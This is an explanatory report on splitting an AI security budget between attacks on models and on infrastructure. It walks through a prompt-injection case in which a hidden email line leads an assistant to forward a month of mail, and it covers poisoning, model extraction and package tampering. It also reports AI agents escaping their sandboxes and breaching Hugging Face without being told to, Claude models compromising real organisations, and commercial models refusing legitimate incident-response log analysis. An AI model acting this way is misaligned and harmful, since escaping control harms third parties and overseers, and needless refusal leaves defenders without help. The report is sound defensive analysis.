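# Dividing an AI security budget between attacks on the model and attacks on the infrastructure

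## The two kinds of attack and the budget question

An AI system is software built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from learned numbers (its weights) rather than rules a programmer wrote. Attackers can target such a system in two ways. A model-level attack works through the model's inputs, outputs or training data, without breaking into the computers that run it. An infrastructure attack targets the servers, cloud accounts, credentials, software packages or staff access around the model. The two kinds of attack require different defences, so an organisation with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

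### One system from end to end

A hypothetical furniture retailer has an assistant, built from standard parts, that answers customers and issues refunds. A customer writes that a table arrived cracked and attaches a photo. The retailer's application, which is ordinary web software, receives the message, fetches the order and the returns policy from its data stores, and combines all of this with the firm's standing instructions in one block of text, called the prompt. The model then generates text that includes a reply to the customer and may include a request to use a tool, such as the refund system. The application carries out that request with whatever permissions the retailer gave it. A model that can act through tools in this way is called an agent.

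Beneath the application, a program called the model server loads the weights onto machines in a cloud account. Server and application both depend on software packages written by outside developers, and the model, the data and the hosting may each come from a different supplier. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a reference work by security practitioners, summarizes this as "The model is not the system." Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, divides the system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and adds that data takes over some of the role that code has in ordinary software. A sentence in a returned-goods form can therefore matter as much as a bug.

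| Part | Model-level way in | Infrastructure way in |
|---|---|---|
| User | Type hostile instructions, or send an altered photo | Log in with a customer's stolen password |
| Application and data stores | Plant text in an email or document that the model will read | Exploit a bug in the web software and read the database |
| Model | Copy it through repeated queries, or plant bad training data | Take the weights file from storage |
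| Tools | Publish a tool with instructions hidden in its description | Steal the agent's key to the refund system |
| Model server | Send inputs that use up computing time | Find a server open to the internet with no login |
| Cloud account | None | Take over an administrator's account |
| Software packages | None | Slip malicious code into a package |
| Suppliers | Supply a dataset with poisoned examples | Break into the company that hosts the model |

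The model-level attacks have names that need an example each.

- Prompt injection: a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate, an example from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It is indirect injection, because the applicant never touches the system.
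- Adversarial input: someone puts stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car's model no longer recognises it.
- Poisoning: an attacker posts doctored material on websites from which a developer will later collect training data.
- Model extraction: a competitor sends a model thousands of questions and trains a copy on the answers.
- Model inversion: an outsider queries a face-recognition model again and again and uses the answers to reconstruct a likeness of one of the people it can recognise.
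- Membership inference: an outsider works out, from the answers of a model trained on loan defaults, whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

Infrastructure attacks will look familiar to anyone who has worked in IT. An intruder might find a model server that requires no login, or steal an agent's access key, which is easier when several agents share one. An employee whose account has access to the model's weights might copy them. In one case in Google's *Risks*, an attacker got a malicious package into a test build of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

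### Sorting an attack

The rest of this report classifies attacks by the attacker's first way in, because the same damage can come through either the model or the infrastructure. Someone who wants a copy of a model can hack into a cloud environment and take the file, or query the model and train an imitation. Google lists these as separate risks, and under this rule the theft is an infrastructure attack and the imitation is a model-level one. Poisoning splits the same way. Posting bad data on a public page is a model-level attack because it doesn't require breaking into anything. If the attacker hacks the training database to insert the same samples, it is an infrastructure attack, even though it takes effect later, through the model.

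Other classifications divide attacks differently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, classifies attacks by technique and lists eleven that are specific to AI. Two of these count as infrastructure attacks under the first-way-in rule: malicious model files that run code on the victim's machine, and Rowhammer, in which an attacker with access to physical memory corrupts a model or leaks it. The guide leaves out plain theft of a model through unauthorised access because ordinary security should already cover it, but a budget has to include the cost of that security.

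The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, describes a company that gives an agent broad write access so it can install patches on the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Although the attacker is an employee, this counts as a model-level attack because it was carried out through a prompt. The obvious fix is to remove the agent's permission to delete logs, which would also have stopped an outsider with a stolen key. Defences that reduce losses from both kinds of attack are called shared controls, and they are the main reason an AI security budget doesn't divide neatly between the two.

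Some attacks use both routes in turn. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that an attacker can use an ordinary code-injection bug to alter what the model reads and so set up a prompt injection. The rule counts these attacks under their first step, which is a little arbitrary but stops anyone from counting the same loss twice.

### Who attacks, and with what

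A threat model is a written guess about what an attacker wants, what they can reach, what they know, and how much time and money they have. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe seven types of attacker, from a person who can only send prompts to an operator with privileged access. Four broad types are enough for a budget.

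An anonymous user may want free service, forbidden answers or fun. They can send prompts and see replies, they may know which model family the chatbot uses but not its hidden instructions, and they may give up after an evening. A criminal group wants money. It can try the same attack on thousands of firms, buy stolen passwords, and plant text in emails and web pages that other people's agents will read. An insider needs few resources because they already have access to logs, prompts, data stores or deployment settings and know which are valuable. A state may want to steal the model's weights or commit sabotage, and it can wait for years and recruit an insider.

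The attacker's access decides which attacks belong in the plan at all. In the tables of Kiribuchi and colleagues, extracting a model takes a massive number of queries, some prompt injections take nothing more than ordinary input, and Rowhammer takes access to physical memory. A furniture shop can probably leave states out. A frontier developer can't, and may not be able to buy its way to safety either: Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, conclude that the large laboratories face state threats beyond what any single company can handle. The experts' top-ranked priority was a national deterrence strategy, which is not something a company can put in its budget. (Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses.)

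An attacker can also move from one of these types to another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

### Likelihood, impact and what is left over

To compare the risk of a leaking cloud account with that of an easily tricked chatbot, a firm must measure both in the same unit. The usual measure is expected annual loss, the probability of a damaging event in a year (its likelihood) multiplied by the event's average cost (its impact). Suppose the retailer estimates that a serious refund fraud has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 million, and that a new control would reduce that chance to 4%.

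Without the control: 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year  
With the control: 0.04 × $2,000,000 = $80,000 a year

The $80,000 is the residual risk, the expected loss that remains after the defences are in place. The control saves $120,000 a year on average, so the retailer should pay at most that much for it. The method is attractive because the same calculation works for a prompt filter and for stronger access controls on the cloud account.

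Expected annual loss is simple to calculate, but its inputs are hard to estimate. A laboratory test measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, which is different from the chance of a loss in a year. If each attempt works 5% of the time and an attacker can make twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 64%. If nobody attacks the firm, the chance is zero whatever the test result. An average also hides the rare event that would bankrupt the firm, which the firm may reasonably pay extra to avoid.

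Another option is not to deploy the model. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, removing an unneeded AI component removes all the risk that came with it. The retailer might, for example, have the assistant draft refunds and a clerk send them.

### Why anyone has to choose

A firm has to decide how to divide its AI security budget because money is limited and because defending the model and defending the infrastructure call for different people. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) discusses a review of the literature on red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. The review covered 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component,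 while all of the AI papers did. The AI papers reported none of the scanning or vulnerability analysis that is routine in conventional cyber red teaming. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, but a firm that hires one of these teams is probably wrong to assume it has bought both kinds of test.

The handling of bug reports shows a similar split. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 82% of vendors had no policy specific to AI. The study's rough simplification is that software engineers get the traditional bugs and data scientists get the AI ones.

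The third reason is that different parties control different parts of the system. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three ways to obtain a model. A customer of a hosted model relies on the supplier to secure the model and its servers, but still has to secure its own application, data, identities and tool permissions. A firm that runs somebody else's model on its own machines also has to secure and patch the server and protect the integrity of the model file. A firm that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data and the decision to release the model. Google similarly says that only the model's creator can mitigate data poisoning, only the firm using the model can limit what an agent can do, and both have to address prompt injection.

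A customer using a hosted model cannot retrain it to resist manipulation, however much it spends. It can choose another supplier, write security requirements into the contract, or restrict what the model may access. It often cannot inspect the supplier's systems, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count this lack of visibility among the main obstacles to a sound threat model. A developer has every option open but must divide the same engineers among them.

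The term "AI security" also complicates the budget because vendors use it both for products that protect the firm's AI systems and for AI tools that help the security team with general work, such as sorting alerts. The *Cyber SI Profile* from NIST, the US standards agency (which now writes "Super Intelligence" where its draft had "artificial intelligence"), separates the cybersecurity of AI systems from AI-enabled defence, and lists AI-enabled attacks as a third source of risk. Only the spending on protecting AI systems needs to be divided between model and infrastructure. An alert-sorting tool belongs in the general security budget, but it is also another AI system to protect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns security leaders that poorly designed or governed AI systems can open new attack paths.

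### Two positions

Some security people think securing AI is mostly ordinary security. Lai and Spring argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US cyber agency CISA in 2023, that AI is software and that its special problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. An attacker can change a model's output with a crafted input, but can also break into the machine running the model, using methods that have worked for years. The six agencies behind the 2026 guidance on agents still hold that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and want firms to manage them within existing security frameworks. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, went further and said, "The model is not where the vulnerability is".

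*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) offers some evidence for spending on infrastructure. It sorted the security issues that developers of AI projects reported, and the largest group, with 945 reports, was ordinary system and software problems. But 325 of those reports were about runtime compatibility, which is more often a nuisance than an attack, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The argument from 2023 also assumes that breaking in is at least as easy as fooling the model. That may be true for a camera in a locked building, but if an assistant reads email from strangers, sending it a malicious email is easier than breaking in.

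The opposing view is that models bring a new weakness that ordinary controls do not remove. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Sinha and colleagues add that researchers have studied adversarial images for over a decade with little progress on robustness, whereas a small code change often fixes a conventional vulnerability. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) compares a server without a login to a tool description that carries hidden instructions, and argues that establishing that a vulnerability exists takes different work in each case. An engineer can check whether the login is there, but can only estimate how often a model will obey hostile text, and that estimate may be out of date after the next update.

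As Sinha and colleagues concede, conventional security also has flaws that cannot be fully fixed. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch, so the industry fixes known exploits and makes attacks harder to carry out.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the six-agency guidance and also published David C's post. His main remedy is also conventional, since it places fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system may do. Someone who believes the weakness is new can still spend most of the budget on permissions.

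The remaining dispute is over how to spend the next dollar once logins, patches and permissions are in order. On the first view, it should go to more of these basic controls. On the second, some of it should go to testing and filtering the model, and some systems should not have certain tools at all. Which view is right depends on how often attackers get in through the model and how much they take when they do. The first view is good enough for most buyers if nearly all losses begin with stolen keys and unpatched servers, but not if firms with sound ordinary security keep losing money to planted text.

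## Attacks on the infrastructure around a model

An attacker has four main routes into an AI system that don't involve manipulating the model's input: an exposed model server, a stolen key, a tampered package or model file, and a misconfiguration at a cloud service or supplier. All four are older than modern AI. They matter more for AI systems because the machines are expensive to run, some popular model servers have no login by default, and a model file can contain a program.

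### Exposed model servers

Ollama is a free program for running open models on your own computer. It listens for requests on a fixed network port and by default doesn't check who sent them. This is reasonable on a laptop that nobody else can reach. But if an engineer puts the same machine on the public internet, perhaps so a colleague can use it from home, anyone who finds the address can control Ollama as the owner can.

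To find an exposed Ollama server, an attacker needs only a scanner or a search engine such as Shodan, which indexes internet-connected devices. The attacker can then list the server's models, send them prompts, and download, alter or delete models on the server. At the least, the attacker gains free computing time. Ollama can also pass requests on to cloud models, in which case the owner pays for the attacker's prompts, and a flaw in the server may expose files on the machine's disk. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers on Shodan and cites a longer survey that found 152,137 over 362 days. The larger figure is cumulative, so it includes servers that have since gone offline.

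Elzer and colleagues built decoys, or honeypots, to see what strangers do with such servers. The decoys imitated Ollama but had no model behind them. The researchers ran four for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. Two were in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums. Real servers are slow, so the researchers added delays, including 512 seconds for a mid-sized model to "download".

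The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the visitor asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the models or the service | 230,841 | 79.36% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.27% |
| A change to the models | 3,983 | 1.37% |

Most of this was reconnaissance, and some of it was innocent, since research scanners contact every server they can find. More than half of the prompts were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, probably to check that a model was really answering.

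The total of 3,983 attempts to change models overstates the scale of sabotage, because 3,832 of them were downloads from just 45 addresses. One decoy received 3,593 of the downloads. In 2,232 cases the visitor asked for a model whose name suggested a test of access, such as one containing the word "nonexistent".

The more serious attempts were rarer. In 55 download requests, the visitor replaced the model's name with the path to a sensitive file, such as cloud credentials, private keys or the machine's password file. Other requests contained internal web addresses, in an attempt to make the server fetch information from services that outsiders can't reach (server-side request forgery). Some visitors tried to make the machine mine cryptocurrency by hiding commands in the recipe for a new model. In another 27 requests, visitors tried to plant a message announcing a break-in and asking for a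 Bitcoin donation. One attacker worked through a series of supposedly published flaw numbers, some of which don't exist.

The main finding for a budget is that strangers will find an exposed server. Nobody advertised the decoys, but each received traffic from at least 717 addresses in twelve weeks, and requests to generate text came from 1,013 addresses in all. A firm that leaves a server open should estimate the yearly probability of an attempt at close to 100%. The study can't be used to estimate the probability of a loss, because no attack on a decoy could succeed. The traffic is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, and one attacker can use many addresses.

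The study provides even less evidence about prompt injection. Visitors did try to extract hidden instructions and to call tools that read files, but the researchers saw no indirect injection. They could hardly have seen any, because the decoys had no real model, customer data or working tools, and read no emails or web pages in which anyone could plant text. These numbers therefore don't show that attackers prefer infrastructure.

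### Stolen keys and tokens

Programs log in to one another with keys and tokens, strings of characters that work much like passwords. An attacker might find a copy of one in published code, in the settings of a hacked machine or at a supplier. The attacker can then use it to log in to a service as the program it was issued to, and read or do whatever that program could, without exploiting any flaw in the service.

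Using AI creates more keys for attackers to steal. An assistant is useful when it can reach the firm's mail, files and customer records, and each connection needs its own token. A key to a hosted model is also worth stealing because the thief can run expensive requests that are charged to the owner.

The largest case of this kind involved Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites. The law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that intruders entered the development platform of Drift's maker, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce and Google Workspace accounts. From August 8 they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker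 News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on August 20 Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, which cancelled the old tokens, but did not tell them at the time that the tokens had been stolen.

The stolen tokens belonged to an AI chatbot, but the attackers didn't have to trick it, so even a perfect prompt filter would not have stopped them. The customers couldn't have prevented the break-in at Salesloft. They could only have limited the data that Drift's token gave access to, or noticed the sudden increase in the amount of data being read with it.

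### Tampered packages and model files

An attacker who wants to tamper with a package needs a way to publish under a name that developers trust. They add malicious code to the package and wait for people to install it. The code then runs with the access of whoever installed it, and often starts by searching for more keys.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, explains how the malicious package got into PyTorch's test build in 2022. PyTorch kept a component named torchtriton in its own package index. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software, and the standard installer gave priority to the public copy. The malicious package collected usernames, settings and files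 from people's home directories.

Attackers can similarly break in through model files. Pickle, a widely used format, stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it in memory. An attacker can add any command to those instructions, and it runs when someone opens the file, before the model is used. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A year later, after several attempts to prevent the trick, researchers were still finding models that used it. Keras, a machine-learning library, added a safe mode but kept the old loading code for older files, so an attacker can get around it by supplying a file in the old format.

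Smith and Ingram argue, much as Lai and Spring did, that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. They add the condition "assuming cyber access", and the infrastructure budget is for denying attackers that access.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a firm's software use many model suppliers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched each machine for cloud credentials, private keys and database passwords to send to the attacker, and PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), by the security company NetSPI, put LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million in a month, an average of about 88,000 every 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably much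 lower, because many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's build system didn't specify which version of the scanner to use, and it picked up a copy that attackers had compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, so it could read the long-lived publishing credentials stored in the settings. The attackers used those credentials to publish their own versions of LiteLLM. Security tools need access to many things, so installing another one can add risk.

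The damage from the LiteLLM compromise may have reached a frontier developer. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces outsiders' access to a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a firm that handles data for AI companies, and traces that breach to the LiteLLM compromise. If that account is right, a package that was online for less than an hour exposed Anthropic through Mercor.

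### Misconfigured services and suppliers

In the simplest version of this route, an engineer at the retailer marks a cloud storage folder as public, and the attacker needs only its address. The attacker copies the files and uses any keys among them to get into other systems. The same mistake at a supplier is harder to deal with because the retailer can't see it.

A bad setting can also let a model attack outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models left a test environment and compromised real organisations. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, for leaving the machines running Claude open to the internet. The affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions.

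In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through third-party software for sales, HR and IT, not through Claude. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

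Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached a limited set of systems and no model weights, source code or customer conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours don't include those failed attempts, and Cathedral succeeded only when it attacked a product Anthropic had bought. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

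Neither company is neutral. Cathedral sells AI security tools, its report was still a draft, and Anthropic accuses it of not disclosing all its testing. The Washington Post asked an outsider, Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Stamos thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said every company struggles with connected third-party software. Anthropic switched the product off until the vendor confirmed a fix.

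### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In the most serious infrastructure case of 2026, a group of AI agents used several of these routes against a victim nobody had told them to attack. This account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's own disclosure.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products have, could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They got out by exploiting flaws in an internal server that supplied the sandboxes with software packages and could reach the internet. Some of their tasks may have had no solution, and the agents went looking for answers on other companies' systems. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online,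 then combined several flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. It describes a malicious dataset that made the company's data-processing system run code. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models or its published packages. Such tampering might have spread the damage to its users.

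This was an infrastructure attack under the first-way-in rule, because it began with exposed credentials and not with a prompt to a Hugging Face model. The expected cost of a similar attack on an ordinary firm is hard to estimate. Few criminals have OpenAI's computing power or an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

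Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI adds that one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI needed someone who could put the warnings together and had the authority to halt a test, and a more sensitive detector would probably not have helped much.

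Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused the work because the logs were full of attack code, so it used an open model on its own machines. It advises other firms to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident, a cost that few security budgets are likely to include.

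### What the defences do

Authentication makes a server verify each caller's identity. It would have stopped nearly everything the Ollama decoys recorded, because their visitors relied on there being no login, but it does not stop a thief with a valid token.

Secret management is meant to guard against that thief. A firm keeps its keys in a protected store, gives each one narrow access, and makes it expire or replaces it often. Expiry doesn't keep out an attacker who can renew the keys. The known thefts from Salesforce came months after the break-in at Salesloft, when short-lived tokens would normally have expired, but the attackers had also taken the refresh tokens that renew them. Only cancelling the tokens shut the attackers out.

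A signed artifact is a package or model file with a cryptographic mark that shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The malicious LiteLLM versions bypassed the official build, so users who checked for a signature could have rejected them if the attackers couldn't reach the signing key. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which are ready-made bundles of the software and everything it needs, but the March attack came through PyPI and didn't affect users of the official image. The company is moving to temporary credentials for publishing to PyPI. A signed file can still be malicious, so Smith and Ingram also recommend scanning models for malicious code and testing them in isolation.

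Network isolation puts barriers between machines so that a break-in on one doesn't give an attacker access to the rest. LiteLLM is separating its tests and scans from its publishing step for this reason. The usual weakness is a service that the isolation still allows machines to reach, and agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes through the one service they were allowed to reach.

The evidence on how much each of these controls reduces the chance of a loss comes mostly from companies explaining, after an incident, what would have stopped it. Dholakia and Jaff list their changes without estimating how much risk each one removes, and nobody in these cases compared similar firms with and without a given control. The closest thing to a comparison comes from LiteLLM's users. Those using the official Docker image, which specifies, or pins, the exact version of each component, escaped the attack, while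 anyone who installed the latest version from PyPI during the attack did not. That is strong evidence about one attack, but a firm can't infer from it whether pinning reduces its yearly risk by 5% or 50%.

A firm can still rank the controls. Adding a login to an exposed server and pinning package versions cost little and block attacks that have happened before, so they are worth doing even if the estimates are badly off. Rebuilding a network is expensive, so a firm needs the missing figures to judge whether it is worth doing.

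### Less time to patch

Patching, the remaining standard defence, closes a flaw once the software's maker has published a fix. But attackers can then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If a firm takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take 20 days to turn it into a working attack, the firm is exposed for 10 days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. To get back to 10 days, the firm would have to install fixes within 11 days.

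Those numbers are invented, and reliable ones are hard to find, but the direction is clear. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, has identified thousands of software flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Project Glasswing*. US Senator Mark Warner said an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. His remark also describes how long it took to break in, but planning patches requires knowing the time from a published fix to the first attack.

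Restricting the best models may not delay attackers for long. In the same Associated Press report, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders argue that Anthropic's Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Defenders can use such models too, and about 150 more organisations in critical sectors are getting access to Mythos Preview. But once they find a flaw, somebody still has to write the fix, test it and install it on every affected machine.

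Faster patching also has limits, because some flaws have no fix yet. The agents that entered Hugging Face used such flaws, and against those a firm depends on isolation, narrow credentials and quick detection. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI speeding up every stage of an attack is a greater danger than AI writing exploits at scale. On that view, some of the money for faster patching should go to faster response.

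Installing updates quickly also conflicts with the lesson of the LiteLLM case. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to wait before adopting a new version of a package, so that someone has time to notice tampering. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions in March. But waiting a day for every update also leaves known flaws open for an extra day, just as attackers are getting quicker. The sensible compromise is probably to delay routine upgrades but install fixes for known flaws on anything that faces the internet as soon as someone has checked where they came from. Someone has to tell these fixes from routine upgrades each time, so the firm needs to budget for staff as well as software.

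## Prompt injection

Patching offers little help against prompt injection, because a model that obeys a malicious email is doing roughly what its developer trained it to do, which is to follow instructions in text. The model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as a single text.

### From planted text to action

Suppose a manager at the furniture retailer has an assistant that can read and send email. The attack below adds details to an example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report of test results published with the model.

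1. The attacker sends the manager a dull message about a delivery. It contains a line in white letters on a white background, asking for the last month of internal messages to go to an outside address.
2. The manager asks the assistant to summarise the inbox.
3. The application passes this request to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with a request to use the mail tool.
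4. The application fetches the messages, adds them (hidden line included) to the text the model has already received, and runs the model again.
5. If the injection works, the model's next output is a request to forward a month of mail.
6. The application checks that the assistant may send email, which it may, and sends it.

The manager gets a summary and may notice nothing. The attacker needs no password and doesn't have to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and attack every agent that summarises one.

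The damage becomes possible at the fourth step. Developers put markers between the parts of a prompt, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model still processes everything as a single sequence. The markers are also text, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned to treat them as boundaries. Planted text can imitate an official instruction and draw the model's attention (the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word influences the next one) away from the real instructions.

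Prompt injection would sometimes be hard to detect even for a perfect reader, because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate command depending on the context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wanted a summary, the line is part of the content. If the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. A list of forbidden sentences therefore can't work, and a defence that ignores every instruction in a document would break any agent whose job is to follow instructions in documents.

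### "Inherently confusable"

Web developers once had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

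David C wrote his December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre because he kept meeting security professionals who expected to fix prompt injection the way they fix SQL injection. SQL injection can be fixed because a database can receive commands and data separately. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, so an engineer has no separate channel for untrusted text.

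David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. This is an old term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The retailer's assistant fits this description because it has permission to send the manager's mail and the attacker doesn't. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks firms should work on reducing the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it does.

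In practice this means assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst result would be. David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule the assistant could summarise a stranger's email but couldn't forward the manager's mail while doing so. The drawback is that the manager may well want the assistant to act on what strangers write. David C also advises logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

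SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and defaults improved only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears that language models will follow the same pattern. His argument is about how models are built, so it rules out a guarantee against prompt injection but doesn't establish how low the risk could go. A model with no internal boundary between instructions and data might obey planted text half the time or once in a million attempts.

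OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gavish (2026) likewise writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem a company solves once and then moves on from.

### What the defences cost

Training is the defence that only a developer can apply. The developer gives the model many examples of planted instructions and adjusts its weights until it mostly ignores them. This adds no delay when the model runs, and customers benefit by choosing a better-trained model. However, an agent trained this way may also ignore instructions it should follow.

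Two defenses against prompt injection cost almost nothing because they add just a few words to each prompt. Spotlighting uses special symbols to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching keeps the model from losing track of the user's request by repeating it after the untrusted text.

An input classifier is a second model, often a small one, that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injection. Checking every document takes time and computing power, but dealing with false alarms may well cost more. Suppose the retailer's agents read 10,000 documents a day, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest produces about 59 alarms, of which 50 are false. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes nearly five hours a day. These numbers are invented, but the pattern appears whenever attacks are rare.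 The firm could save the labour by blocking flagged documents automatically, but it would then miss some customers' genuine complaints.

More elaborate defences cost more. MELON, for example, requires the firm to pay for a second run of the agent, which replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool output and not from the user.

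Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Text filters used little computing but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Defences that control the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work. They also explain that published results tend to overstate how well defences work because, in most benchmarks, the user's prompt contains the whole task. A defence that suppresses everything in the documents therefore still scores well, but a real agent often has to read a file to determine its next step.

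### When the attacker adapts

Most papers on these defences test them against a fixed list of known attacks and report that almost nothing got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

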